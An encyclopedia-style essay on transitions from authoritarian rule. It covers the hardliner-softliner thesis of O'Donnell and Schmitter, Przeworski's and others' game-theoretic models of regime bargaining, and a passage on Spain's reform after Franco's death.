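# Splits among rulers and bargains between softliners and hardliners in transitions from authoritarian rule

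## The claim that dictatorships open when their rulers divide

A transition from authoritarian rule is the interval between a dictatorship and the regime that replaces it. Such transitions became common in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Junior officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974, and Greece and Spain changed regimes soon afterwards. Most of South America, several East Asian countries and communist Eastern Europe followed over the next two decades. In *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, the political scientist Philippe Schmitter counted more than seventy attempts at democracy worldwide since 1974.

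Many scholars look for the cause of these openings inside the regime. In their account, members of the ruling group disagree over whether they can keep governing by force, and the faction that wants to relax control seeks allies among people the regime has excluded. Adam Przeworski, who later modeled the bargaining as a game, called this search for outside support "the first critical threshold" in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*. If these scholars are right, opponents of a dictatorship can achieve little until its rulers divide.

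### Liberalization and democratization

The standard vocabulary comes from *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), by Schmitter and the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell. In their definition, a transition starts when some or all of the authoritarian rulers announce that they will widen the rights of individuals and groups, and other people believe them. They require belief because a transition cannot start with an announcement that changes nobody's behavior. They therefore leave out the plebiscite that General Augusto Pinochet held in Chile in 1980 to ratify his rule. A transition ends when a new regime is in place, whether a democracy, another dictatorship or a revolutionary government. Until then, all sides fight over the rules of politics, knowing that the rules will favor some of them later.

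Liberalization occurs when rulers ease repression and grant some rights but keep control of who governs. These rights include fair trials, private correspondence and free speech for individuals, and the freedom to associate and publish without censorship for groups. Democratization goes further, establishing rules under which elections decide who governs and no one can overturn the result.

Brazil liberalized for years without democratizing. Its generals relaxed censorship in 1972 and allowed a real contest in the legislative elections of 1974, and opposition parties later won many seats in Congress and several important governorships. But until 1984 the military gave them no chance to compete for the presidency under democratic rules. O'Donnell and Schmitter call a regime like this a *dictablanda*, a Spanish pun on "dictatorship" and "soft". They use *democradura* for a democracy that restricts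 the freedoms of some groups or keeps some issues away from elected representatives. Later writers often speak of hybrid regimes, which hold multiparty elections but prevent a fair contest for power.

Rulers find it hard to stop a liberalization where they intended. O'Donnell and Schmitter, following Przeworski, explain that new rights make speaking out less risky, and when the first people to use them go unpunished, others follow. Rulers can still withdraw the rights, and some have. But every country O'Donnell and Schmitter examined that became democratic had first gone through a period of liberalization, though a very short one in Portugal and Greece.

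### Hardliners, softliners, moderates and radicals

O'Donnell divided the members of an authoritarian regime into *duros* and *blandos*, or hardliners and softliners. Hardliners want authoritarian rule to continue and prefer repression to concessions. Some care mainly about their posts and their share of the spoils, and a government could buy them out at the right moment. The core consists of officers and officials who see democracy as a disease that it is their mission to stamp out. They keep plotting coups long after a transition has begun. Softliners think the regime must open up if it is to last or its members are to leave power safely.

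The opposition divides as well. Moderates are willing to bargain with softliners and give them guarantees, while radicals, whom O'Donnell called maximalists, want the regime removed with no guarantees to its members. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, also describes an opportunist opposition, mostly former regime supporters who change sides late and have no serious commitment to democracy. People move between all these positions.

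Softliners need not be democrats. O'Donnell and Schmitter write that in the early years of a dictatorship they may be indistinguishable from hardliners, since both hold important posts and accept repression. The two differ later, when softliners come to see that the regime will need some form of electoral legitimacy, and that it must restore certain freedoms fairly soon if moderate opponents and foreign observers are to take its elections seriously. This view reflects a weakness of dictatorships founded after 1945. Fascist rulers between the wars could present authoritarian government as a permanent and superior system, but their successors mostly promised democracy in the future while practicing repression in the present, which raised the question of when democracy would come.

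Softliners differ in what they want from an opening. Some have got what they wanted from the regime and are ready to retire. Others hope to stop at a limited liberalization that keeps them in office, or expect to win elections under the new rules. Mainwaring finds few true democrats among the leaders who started liberalizations, and he argues that many of them mistook the silence of a repressed population for support. President Hugo Banzer of Bolivia did not feel defeated when he began an electoral transition in November 1977. The Argentine military in 1973, the Brazilian generals in 1974 and the Uruguayan junta in 1980 also overestimated their popularity.

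Softliners also struggle to win support for an opening when conditions best suit it. Rulers can best control an opening when the economy is growing and nobody threatens them, but hardliners can then ask why anyone should put the regime's achievements at risk. O'Donnell and Schmitter conclude that most regimes miss this chance and begin to liberalize only in a crisis.

### What O'Donnell and Schmitter claimed in 1986

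O'Donnell and Schmitter claim that every transition begins as a "direct or indirect" result of serious divisions among the rulers themselves. These divisions run "principally along the fluctuating cleavage between hard-liners and soft-liners". They add that opponents alone cannot force a transition on a regime that keeps its cohesion, its capacity to repress and its willingness to do so. If a regime keeps all three, they expect either no change or an armed revolution.

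O'Donnell and Schmitter cite Brazil and Spain as cases in which divisions among the rulers directly caused the transition. High officials in both countries decided to liberalize while the opposition was weak and disorganized. In Portugal, middle-ranking officers took the initiative. In Greece, Peru and the Argentina of about 1970, strong civilian opposition heavily influenced the decision, although softliners still needed purges and putsches before they controlled enough posts to carry it out. O'Donnell and Schmitter acknowledge that military defeat had been the most frequent setting for transitions in the decades before they wrote, but they treat Argentina's war over the Falklands and the Greek junta's intervention in Cyprus as gambles by regimes already in trouble.

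The words "direct or indirect" make the thesis hard to refute. It fits a junta whose generals quarrel because strikes have shut down the capital as well as one whose generals quarrel in private over the succession. O'Donnell and Schmitter's treatment of Brazil and Spain is also not entirely consistent. They name the two as the clearest cases of a split that leads to an opening, but remark two pages later that self-confident regimes decided on a transition without much prior internal disintegration. They reconcile the two statements by saying that such decisions usually hide rising tensions within the ruling coalition. They may be right, but researchers who look for hidden tension in a dictatorship will generally find some.

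O'Donnell and Schmitter use the phrase "playing coup poker" for what happens once the opening has begun. Softliners first threaten to return to repression unless the opposition accepts a modest liberalization. The threat loses force as everyone comes to see that hardliners who staged a coup would have to overthrow the softliners too. From then on, softliners and opposition moderates share an interest in keeping the transition going. O'Donnell and Schmitter regard this mostly unspoken understanding as the foundation of later negotiated pacts, in which each side limits its use of power in return for guarantees. The understanding holds better when the softliners include respected officers, because plotters then have to move against their own colleagues in a divided army.

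None of this predicts how a transition will end, and O'Donnell and Schmitter deny having a theory at all. They think classes, parties and armies are too divided and hesitant during a transition for the usual categories of social science to work, and that accident, haste, poor information and individual talent often decide the result. They compare a transition to a game of chess on several levels, in which an unknown number of players shove one another to reach the board and dispute the rules at every move.

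The wider public enters mainly at this later stage. Once people see that dissent is less dangerous, artists and intellectuals usually speak out first. Business owners, lawyers and other professionals, human rights groups, trade unions and neighborhood associations then join them, in what O'Donnell called the resurrection of civil society. Sometimes these groups merge for a while into a "popular upsurge" that claims to speak for the whole people and demands more than the softliners meant to give. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that an upsurge carries a transition further than it would otherwise go, but that it always subsides. They saw little of it in Spain or Greece and most of it in Portugal, and thought it more likely where change was fast and unexpected. Against the usual advice, they argued that opponents should step up their activity when a coup seems near, because wider opposition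 makes repression riskier, provided they do not threaten such things as the army's chain of command or private property.

### Where the thesis came from

Sixteen years earlier, Dankwart Rustow had turned attention to how democracies come into existence. His *Transitions to Democracy* (1970) described the explanations then in favor. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and others tied stable democracy to high incomes, literacy and city life, while other writers tied it to citizens' beliefs and attitudes. In *Sweden's Transition to Democracy* (1971), Rustow objected that both groups were studying countries that were already democratic. Their findings might help to explain how a democracy survives, but they did little to explain how an oligarchy or a dictatorship becomes one. A correlation also could not show whether wealth produces democracy or the reverse.

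Rustow used Sweden as his test case. At the start of the twentieth century it had one of the narrowest electorates of any country with a representative constitution, and by 1921 it had given the vote to adult men and women. Yet in 1900 it had lower urbanization, fewer telephones per head and lower enrollment in secondary and higher education than the countries Lipset later classed as stable Latin American dictatorships. Broad agreement on democracy came after its adoption. The officeholders who consented to the suffrage reforms did so mostly for reasons other than believing that democracy was the best or most just form of government, which makes them similar to O'Donnell's softliners. Rustow also observed that power in Sweden was divided among the king, cabinet, two chambers and an independent bureaucracy, so the defenders of the old order seldom faced the reformers as a united body. In a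 note to *民主转型* (Rustow 2023), an abridged Chinese translation of the 1970 article, the editor summarizes Rustow's general model as a preparatory struggle, a decision and a period of habituation, with national unity as the only background condition.

Argentina led O'Donnell to distrust the same theories. *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change* (Biekart 2015) recounts that in the early 1970s he had argued that industrial growth in Brazil and Argentina had led to military dictatorship, the opposite of what Lipset's work suggested. In 1978 Abraham Lowenthal invited him and a few others to plan a project at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research center in Washington founded by Congress, and they chose to study transitions. They held a first workshop in September 1979. According to Middlebrook's report on the proceedings of the October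 1980 conference, *Notes on Transitions from Authoritarian Rule in Latin America and Latin Europe*, the group was by then comparing thirteen cases. Seven countries had reached some form of democracy, Brazil and Mexico had only liberalized, Nicaragua had gone through a revolution, and in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile transitions had failed or authoritarian rule had continued. The results appeared in four volumes in 1986.

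Przeworski described the mood of the project in a talk published as *Democratization Revisited* by the Social Science Research Council, an American research body. About forty scholars attended, and nobody mentioned Lipset or Barrington Moore, who had traced democracy and dictatorship to the agrarian class structures of earlier centuries. Both seemed too deterministic to people who wanted to know how political movements could bring down dictatorships. Lowenthal called the group's attitude "thoughtful wishing". Przeworski recalled that most members were socialists of some kind, and that they accepted painful social and economic compromises because they wanted above all to stop the killing. Schmitter remembers having almost no earlier literature to draw on. He and O'Donnell "ransacked" their colleagues' case studies, and he went back to Machiavelli for the two ideas he considers fundamental,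 uncertainty and the capacity of political actors to shape events.

These scholars therefore had a motive for preferring explanations that left room for choice and negotiation. But the rival explanation did badly when Przeworski tested it statistically. Income per head predicted none of the 49 collapses of dictatorships between 1950 and 1990, and with every other economic and cultural variable he could find, he predicted two. That wealth failed as a predictor does not establish that splits among rulers open dictatorships, as Przeworski acknowledged. He thought scholars still lacked a good account of the short-term politics too.

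### Who moved first, and what the softliners gained

Mainwaring agrees that a regime united in wanting to stay in power will not liberalize, but he questions whether a faction that favors liberalization must come first. Members of a regime may quarrel over something else, such as opening the economy to foreign trade, without intending to end authoritarian rule. The quarrel gives the public a chance to protest, the protests deepen the quarrel, and softliners emerge only as the regime weakens. Argentina followed roughly this course between 1969 and 1973, and Mainwaring takes the evidence from O'Donnell's own research.

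According to Biekart, O'Donnell considered mass mobilization critical for pushing a transition past the point where softliners wanted to stop, while Schmitter thought its role was limited. Looking back, Schmitter maintained that mass mobilization usually came after a transition had begun, with exceptions such as Peru, South Korea, the Philippines, Czechoslovakia and South Africa. He argued that autocrats had become better at suppressing revolutionaries but could not prevent factions in their own ranks. The dispute continued in *Transitions to Democracy* (1997), a special issue of *Comparative Politics* in Rustow's memory, where Ruth Berins Collier and James Mahoney wrote about labor's role and Nancy Bermeo wrote about what she called "myths of moderation".

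Schmitter also concedes that elites often opened their regimes because they feared greater mobilization later. This makes it harder to infer causes from the order of events. If some generals break with their colleagues in the spring because they expect a general strike in the autumn, the public has caused the split even though the split came first.

Softliners may gain different things from outside allies in different countries. Voters can give them the electoral legitimacy they believe the regime lacks. Civilian politicians can serve as a counterweight to hardliners who threaten a coup, an idea Mainwaring takes from Alfred Stepan, though the politicians also gain influence of their own. Protesters may help softliners without any agreement between them by making repression harder. For Spain, Portugal, Brazil and the transitions that followed, the thesis therefore depends on whether the rulers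 divided before the public pressed them or because it did, and on what the softliners obtained from outside the regime that they could not have found within it.

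## How the bargaining has been modelled as a game

The claim that rulers divide before they open the regime doesn't explain how any one of them decides to break with the others. Przeworski tried to fill this gap with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In *Adam Przeworski*, a conversation with Munck (2003), he traced the idea to conversations over drinks in Spain in the mid-1970s and Poland in the mid-1980s, where people analyzed politics in strategic terms. He also distrusted arguments that inferred alliances directly from interests. At a conference in the 1970s, he asked the Brazilian sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso how he knew that a given set of classes would form the alliances he described. Cardoso replied that Przeworski was asking for "empty formalisms". Przeworski thought the same interests might permit one alliance,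 several or none, and that he needed formal tools to find out which.

### When an insider breaks ranks

Przeworski's first model, in his paper for the Wilson Center project, concerns a single member of the ruling bloc, either a person or a group, who must decide whether to join a move to open the regime. The move needs *k* participants to succeed. An insider who joins with fewer than *k* − 1 others can expect severe punishment, but one who joins with at least *k* − 1 others is on the winning side and can expect a reward. An insider who stays loyal keeps the benefits of power if fewer than *k* others move, and is on the losing side if *k* or more do. Przeworski drew the payoffs for joining and for staying loyal as curves against the number of others taking part, with loyalty higher below the threshold and joining higher above it.

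Neither choice is safe, so insiders' decisions depend heavily on whether they expect the move to succeed. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 10, being left behind is worth 0, and taking part in a failed move is worth −10. An insider who puts the chance of success at *p* expects 20*p* − 10 from joining and 10 − 10*p* from staying loyal, so he should join once *p* passes two-thirds. News that raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.7 would lead a loyal minister to defect, along with colleagues who heard the same news, even though his preferences had not changed. Przeworski concluded that the interests of groups are a poor guide to their behavior when expectations of success shift quickly.

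For this reason Przeworski gave signals a central place. Some are only rumors that somebody is about to act. Others give every insider good grounds to expect a conflict within the bloc. When a regime's founder is close to death and there is no settled procedure for choosing a successor, for example, all the insiders can see that a contest is coming and that their colleagues see it too. Economic crisis, foreign pressure and mass unrest have a similar effect. He suggested that several supposed causes of transitions are better understood as signals of this kind. A wave of strikes may split a government it could never overthrow, because each minister takes it as a sign that other ministers will move.

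He treated the search for outside support as the first threshold of a transition mostly for historical reasons. Cohesive dictatorships had usually fallen in wars, and wherever he saw an opening, some ruling group had turned to people the regime excluded. The diagram also suggests that outside support can reduce the number of colleagues such a group needs, and that a public appeal shows waverers that somebody has already moved.

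### The liberalization game

The first model does not include an opposition that makes choices of its own. Przeworski added one in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), where he called the softliners "liberalizers" at this stage. The game has three steps:

- Softliners stay with the hardliners, and the status quo continues.
- Softliners open the regime, and independent groups outside it choose how to respond.
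  - The groups enter the institutions that the regime offers them, which produces a broadened dictatorship.
  - The groups organize on their own, and the softliners choose again.
    - Softliners repress them, which produces a narrower dictatorship if repression works and an insurrection if it fails.
    - Softliners give way, which produces a transition to democracy.

A broadened dictatorship admits new people to councils, legislatures or licensed parties while the rulers keep control. Softliners rank this outcome first, the status quo second, a transition third, a narrower dictatorship fourth and an insurrection last. The independent groups like a transition best but prefer a broadened dictatorship to repression.

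One solves the game by working backward from the last step. Softliners who face an organized opposition would rather have a transition than either result of repression, so they will give way. The independent groups know this, and since they want a transition more than seats in the regime's institutions, they will organize. At the first step, the softliners foresee that opening leads to a transition, and because they prefer the status quo, they never open.

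If the softliners rank the outcomes differently, the regime opens but still does not become a democracy. Suppose they prefer a narrower dictatorship to a transition, and everyone knows that repression would work. Groups outside the regime will then accept the seats on offer, so the softliners can safely open it. *Chapter 8 Democratic Transitions*, a set of course notes on a textbook version of the game, gives both results, with a weak opposition leading to a broadened dictatorship and a strong one to the status quo. Przeworski told Munck that he considered it one of his discoveries that, under the assumptions he and his colleagues were using, a transition never happens if the main actors have complete information about one another's preferences.

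Since transitions happen, someone must be hiding something or making a mistake. Some softliners may secretly prefer a transition to the status quo. They open the regime knowing that this may lead to a transition, but tell the hardliners that they want only to broaden the regime and will use force if the opposition goes too far. If the hardliners didn't believe them, they would stop the opening at the start.

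Other softliners misjudge the opposition. Suppose they value a broadened dictatorship at 5, the status quo at 4, a narrower dictatorship at 3, a transition at 2 and an insurrection at 1. Repression leads to a narrower dictatorship if it works, with probability *r*, and to an insurrection if it fails. Its expected value is therefore 1 + 2*r*, so they prefer it to a transition when *r* is above one-half. Softliners who put *r* at 0.8 will expect the threat of repression to restrain the opposition, and will open the regime. The opposition may think they are bluffing and organize anyway. When the softliners see the size of the crowds, they may lower their estimate of *r* to 0.3 and accept a transition, which they like less than the status quo they started from. The political scientist Daniel Treisman later counted mistakes by rulers across many transitions.

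In this second story the softliners move first, but the public decides how far the opening goes. If nobody organized, the regime would stop at a broadened dictatorship. Anyone judging by the order of events alone would therefore give the softliners too much credit.

Later modelers have kept the rulers' uncertainty and changed other parts of the model. Slantchev and Matush (2016), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, ask why governments sometimes stop repressing suddenly, at the risk of losing office, even though their security forces are well funded and reliable. They model the ruler's choice between repression and more open contestation.

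### The extrication game

Softliners who can no longer stop at a broadened dictatorship have to consider the terms on which they would leave power. Przeworski's 1988 essay *Democracy as a contingent outcome of conflicts* defined an authoritarian regime as one in which a leader, army, party or bureaucracy can prevent political outcomes that would badly hurt its interests. Nobody has this power in a democracy, so softliners who accept democracy give up a veto and will want something in return.

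Przeworski's extrication game models this exchange. The softliners, whom he now calls "reformers", can side with the hardliners or with the opposition's moderates. The moderates can side with the radicals or with the softliners. The table illustrates his argument by ranking each player's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the softliners' rank first and the moderates' second.

| Softliners side with | Moderates side with | Outcome | Softliners have no following | Softliners could compete in elections | Moderates also want guarantees |
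|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliners | Radicals | Old regime survives | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Hardliners | Softliners | Regime survives with concessions | 4, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Moderates | Softliners | Democracy with guarantees | 3, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Moderates | Radicals | Democracy without guarantees | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

Softliners with no following of their own expect to do badly in any election, so they most prefer an authoritarian regime that makes concessions. They do better by staying with the hardliners, whatever the moderates do. Their payoff from staying is 4 rather than 3 if the moderates seek an alliance with them, and 2 rather than 1 if the moderates join the radicals. The moderates can then do no better than accept the concessions, and the regime survives.

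If the softliners build a party, or come to believe that they could win a respectable share of seats under suitable rules, they now rank democracy with guarantees first. Even so, no outcome is stable. Once the softliners have broken with the hardliners, the moderates gain by joining the radicals and dropping the guarantees. The softliners would then do better to return to the hardliners. Faced with a united regime, the moderates prefer concessions to defeat and turn to the softliners again, who are once more tempted to break with the hardliners. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that for any pair of definite choices, at least one side would do better by changing its own. If the ranks are treated as quantities, then in the only equilibrium each side chooses at random with equal odds, and democracy with guarantees comes about one time in four.

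If the moderates could bind themselves before the softliners chose, they would promise guarantees, because the softliners would then leave the hardliners and the moderates would get 3 instead of 1. Otherwise, they would keep that promise only if they still wanted the guarantees after the softliners had given up power. In the last column, they would still want them, and neither side has a reason to move away from the bargain.

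Moderates might want guarantees because they fear a coup, but Przeworski's Wilson Center paper suggests they may also want protection from radicals. Groups that oppose a dictatorship are fighting their present allies as well as the regime, since each hopes for new institutions that favor its own interests. Rules that limit what a majority can do may therefore protect moderates as well as the old rulers.

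In the same paper Przeworski argued that only promises about institutions can hold. Opposition leaders cannot guarantee a future tax rate, because they may change their minds or lose to a new party, but they can agree on an electoral system that makes some results less likely. His example was Sweden between 1902 and 1907. Once the Conservatives saw that a wider suffrage was unavoidable, they asked for proportional representation, which they thought would keep the Liberals and Social Democrats from winning a majority. The Social Democrats preferred single-member districts in which the leading candidate wins. They would accept proportional representation but refused districts with a run-off, which would have helped the Liberals.

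### Hermansson on democrats and crowds

Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, doubted that people could reach democracy while pursuing their own advantage, as they do in the extrication game. He reduced Przeworski's ideas to a game between a regime and an opposition, each of which either compromises or confronts the other. If both compromise, the result can be democracy. If only one compromises, the other rules alone. If neither does, there is civil war. He assumed that each side would rather have democracy or rule alone than fight a war or submit.

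Four types of player fit these assumptions. Two like ruling alone best and two like democracy best. In each pair, one would rather fight than submit and the other would rather submit. Hermansson combined them into sixteen games and found that mutual compromise is an equilibrium only when both sides like democracy best. He concluded that democracy presupposes convinced democrats. One could object that a regime and its opponents meet repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even between players who would cheat each other in a single game. Hermansson answered that a player who cooperates as long as the other side does, and retaliates otherwise, already resembles someone who prefers democracy and is willing to defend it.

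His mathematical result matches the extrication game, in which the bargain holds only in the last column, where both sides rank it first. But his conclusion about conviction goes further than this result supports. Softliners can rank democracy with guarantees first because they expect to win seats, and moderates because they fear the army. The Swedish officeholders Rustow describes consented to the suffrage largely for such reasons.

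Hermansson's version of liberalization has the same structure as the middle column of the table, and he used it to explain communist reform before Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. The regime likes compromise best but would rather fight than submit. The opposition wants to win outright but would rather submit than fight. When the regime relaxes control, the opposition presses for more, the regime cracks down, the opposition falls silent, and the regime is tempted to relax again. A compromise could hold if the opposition committed itself first, but Hermansson thought this unrealistic. He expected the regime to give up on liberalization and keep its monopoly.

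He had to change the players' preferences to account for 1989. He suggested that repressing dissidents did regimes more harm after the Helsinki accords of 1975, in which communist governments made human rights commitments, and that greater media coverage added to the harm. If open conflict becomes the regime's worst outcome, the regime will compromise whatever the opposition does, and the opposition can take everything. He explained the final loss of power by a change in beliefs. At first both sides expect the regime to win an open conflict, so the opposition submits. Once both expect the regime to lose, it submits instead. The compromise that guarantees the old rulers some power is not an equilibrium before or after the change, which fits Poland poorly, because the communists there did negotiate such guarantees.

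Hermansson admitted that his hypothesis did little more than state that the actors' preferences had changed. To take the explanation further, he used the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model of crowds. In this model, each citizen protests once a certain share of other citizens are protesting. A few activists have a threshold of zero and protest whatever the risk, while loyalists never join. The protest stops changing in size when the share of people protesting equals the share whose thresholds it meets.

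A small change can shift that point a long way. If a town of 100 people has ten activists who always protest, 70 others who will join once twelve people are in the street, and 20 who will never join, the protest stays at ten. But if two of the 70 become slightly bolder and will join a crowd of ten, the crowd grows to twelve and then to 80. Hermansson proposed that the demonstrations in Leipzig and on Prague's Wenceslas Square grew this way, each larger than the one before, which would explain why they surprised protesters as well as governments.

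The threshold model closely resembles Przeworski's tipping diagram, but with citizens in place of insiders. Combining the two gives one answer to the dispute about who moved first. Insiders can take each demonstration as a sign that their colleagues may soon defect, and citizens can take each defection as a sign that protest has become safer. Hermansson similarly suggested analyzing the regime's choices as a game among hawks, doves and centrists, with the centrists deciding the result, but he did not work the game out.

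### Colomer's models of Spain and Poland

In *Transitions by Agreement* (1991), the Spanish political scientist Josep Colomer analysed the choices people faced in Spain after the dictator Francisco Franco's death. He sorted actors into six groups, one for each possible ranking of continuity, reform and rupture (a complete break with the regime). This is more precise than the usual division into hardliners, softliners and opposition. Two people who both like continuity best may disagree about whether reform or rupture would be worse, and only the one who prefers reform to rupture is a likely partner in a reform.

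Colomer argued that a pact is possible in games with a deficient equilibrium, where each side makes its best choice given what the other does, but both end up worse off than they could have been. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. Each side in a transition may fear that the other will take advantage of restraint, so both choose confrontation although both would prefer an agreed reform. To reach a pact, they must look beyond the immediate choice and give each other reasons to cooperate. Colomer distinguished three forms of transition by agreement: factions of the ruling bloc agree on reform among themselves, they open the regime to the opposition under their own control, or the regime collapses suddenly.

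Colomer and Margot Pascual later extended the approach to Poland in *The Polish Games of Transition* (1994). In his essay *Teorías de la transición* (1994), Colomer suggested why the players differ between countries. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party had left little independent social life, so nearly all the strategic actors came from within the party. Poland had other legal parties, an influential Church, some room for popular mobilization and an army that politicians did not wholly control, so an opposition formed outside the ruling party could take part in the bargaining. Colomer did not treat this as a law, because skillful members of a ruling group can shut the opposition out of the decisive bargaining even where it has room to organize.

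His hypothesis also qualifies Przeworski's first threshold. If party factions carried out most of the Soviet transition by themselves, the search for allies outside the ruling bloc is a less general step than the tipping model implies.

### Criticism and replies

Collier and Norden (1992), in *Strategic Choice Models of Political Change in Latin America*, asked when models like the tipping diagram apply. Przeworski had written that a regime does not collapse until somebody has organized an alternative that gives isolated individuals a real choice. Until then, Collier and Norden point out, insiders have no rival coalition whose prospects they could weigh. The diagram still explains why cautious people stay loyal, but the shifting calculations that make it interesting are absent, so it does little to explain how the first alternative arises.

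Collier and Norden also warn that economic conditions sometimes limit people so tightly that focusing on their choices is misleading. They recommend combining the models with studies of resources and constraints, and note that Przeworski gave actors less freedom than the other modelers they reviewed.

Other critics objected to explaining transitions by choices at all. Colomer reports that critics accused O'Donnell and Schmitter's project of leaving out foreign influences, being vague about how elites relate to the masses, and being "voluntarist", or giving too much weight to will. Przeworski recalled in his SSRC talk that critics also attacked his own book for neglecting long-term processes. Colomer replies that social structures have a place in a game because they help determine what people want and how much influence they have. The result still depends on how people's decisions combine,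 often in ways that none of them intended. He thinks game theory is most useful between the start of liberalization, when people reveal their positions, and the first free election, which measures their strength.

A more damaging objection is that modelers can infer preferences from outcomes. A scholar who knows that Spain's softliners negotiated and Poland's in 1981 did not can assign the Spanish softliners the preferences in the middle or last column of the table and the Polish softliners those in the first. The game will then reproduce both outcomes without explaining them. Hermansson concedes much of this in discussing 1989.

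Przeworski accepted a related complaint, that his models were not formal enough, and told Munck that his model was "crude and rudimentary". He said that little game theory about politics existed when he began, that his own skills were limited, and that he wanted only enough of a tool to understand what was going on. On this view, a game is a way to check whether an argument is consistent. For example, the result about complete information follows from rankings that many scholars had found plausible, though few had noticed that those rankings ruled out a transition.

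Consistency with the outcome does not establish what people wanted, but sometimes there is earlier evidence. In Warsaw in June 1986, Jerzy Wiatr, a prominent communist reformer, told Przeworski that the party was starting to think about local elections. Przeworski warned him that the party would lose. Wiatr replied that winning or losing mattered less than "what we will lose", which Przeworski explained as meaning their lives, their jobs or only an election. This is close to the distinction between democracy with and without guarantees, and Wiatr drew it three years before the communists left power. The evidence is a single conversation, which Przeworski recounted seventeen years later, but he did not have to infer Wiatr's preference from the result.

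Casper and Taylor applied game theory to 24 transitions and found that countries installed democratic governments when bargaining among elites went relatively smoothly. They avoided studying only successes by including transitions that ended in continued authoritarian rule. The finding would be more persuasive if one could judge how smoothly the bargaining went without knowing how it ended.

Tereshchenko studied individual officials in East Germany in 1989. He built a game of how members of the elite respond to mass discontent, derived four hypotheses about who would defect, and tested them statistically against officials' posts, ages and length of service. The data supported three of the hypotheses and part of the fourth. Party functionaries and people in offices connected with repression were the most likely to defect, and officials in the party's inner and outer circles supported demands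 for liberalization equally. A modeler who assumed that officials in charge of repression were hardliners would have given many of them the wrong preferences.

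## Spain, 1975 to 1981: reform through the dictatorship's own laws

General Francisco Franco ruled Spain from the end of its civil war in 1939 until his death on November 20, 1975. He left a constitution made up of seven Fundamental Laws, a parliament called the Cortes, and a successor he had chosen, Juan Carlos, who became king two days later. Within a year the Cortes voted to replace itself with an elected parliament. Spain became the standard example of an opening that softliners led from above without breaking the old regime's laws, although historians still disagree about how far strikes and protest pushed them into it.

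### The factions at Franco's death

Journalists called the hardliners "the bunker". Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez found in *Funcionarios y procuradores en Cortes ante la reforma política de 1976* (2023) that nobody ever defined the term clearly. A book published in 1976 counted Carlos Arias Navarro, Franco's last prime minister, and Torcuato Fernández-Miranda among the bunker, yet Fernández-Miranda drafted the law that ended the regime and Arias voted for it. Committed hardliners were a minority. In the spring of 1976, 126 of the roughly 530 deputies signed a protest because the government had let a socialist trade union hold a congress. Some soon withdrew, leaving 97.

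The softliners gathered around the king. Fernández-Miranda was especially useful to them because he presided over both the Cortes and the Council of the Realm, which drew up the shortlist for prime minister. Manuel Fraga, the interior minister, was the best-known softliner in the cabinet. Adolfo Suárez, who ran the Movimiento, the regime's single party, did not appear to be one. According to Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez, he attacked other ministers' plans as a break with the regime. In June 1976 he told Fraga that even indirect participation by the Communist Party in a referendum campaign was a limit they could not cross, but he legalized the party ten months later.

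The opposition, which ranged from Christian Democrats to the far left, demanded a rupture in which a new government would restore freedoms, grant a full amnesty and hold elections. Many softliners also wanted a pluralist democracy but insisted on reaching it through existing law (Sánchez Navarro 1990, *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes*). During 1976 the opposition began to speak of a "negotiated rupture". In practice, this meant accepting elections in which every party could compete, even if the old government organized them (Sánchez-Cuenca 2012, *El cambio político en la Transición española*).

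### Arias and the strikes of early 1976

The king kept Arias in office after Franco's death, but the two men distrusted each other. When a colleague suggested that Arias meet José María Gil-Robles, an elderly Christian Democrat, he answered that Franco would not have received Gil-Robles. His government nevertheless proposed reforms, which Fraga designed as separate laws. In May 1976 the Cortes passed a law on public meetings with only four votes against. In June it passed a law allowing political associations, with just under a hundred against. The same afternoon it began debating the change to the penal code needed to make those associations legal in practice. During the debate, news arrived that gunmen had killed a local Movimiento official in the Basque Country. Hardliners denounced the bill and Arias withdrew it, so joining a party remained a crime even though the new law permitted parties.

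Workers had meanwhile gone on strike in numbers the regime had not faced before. According to official figures that Beneyto reports, Spain averaged 786 strikes and 681,500 lost working days a year between 1963 and 1973. In the first quarter of 1976, large disputes broke out around Madrid and Barcelona and in the Basque city of Vitoria. *Democratización y concienciación en la huelga de Vitoria de 1976* describes how the regime's official union, which grouped workers and employers together, at first calmed disputes in the city's factories but lost many workers' trust when the same disputes flared up again. On March 3, police fired tear gas into a Vitoria church where strikers were meeting and shot at people as they came out, killing five workers.

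*La Transición española (1970-1982)* (Alegría and Navarro 2021), a history written from the revolutionary left, claims that the killings brought the regime close to collapse. Sánchez-Cuenca uses monthly strike figures and a database of almost 2,000 demonstrations, which he compiled with Paloma Aguilar, and concludes instead that protest set softliners against hardliners and made some reform unavoidable. But by mid-March the government believed it could keep control of the streets, and most citizens were too cautious to support a rupture.

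The king asked Arias to resign on July 1. Fernández-Miranda then steered the Council of the Realm into shortlisting Suárez, who came third with 12 of the 16 votes. The king chose Suárez, to general dismay. Share prices fell, the opposition saw only a Movimiento official, and the leading softliners in Arias's cabinet refused to serve under Suárez. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks the surprise helped Suárez. Franco had appointed Arias, so deputies could resist him without defying the king. Suárez was clearly the king's own choice, and Franco's political testament had asked his followers to be as loyal to the king as they had been to him.

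### The Law for Political Reform

Suárez replaced Fraga's series of laws with a single short one based on a draft by Fernández-Miranda. The Law for Political Reform created a Congress of 350 deputies and a Senate, with voters choosing all the deputies and most of the senators. It also let the new parliament rewrite the constitution by an absolute majority and a referendum, whereas Franco's laws required two-thirds of the Cortes and a referendum. Suárez therefore had to meet the two-thirds requirement only once, to pass the reform law itself.

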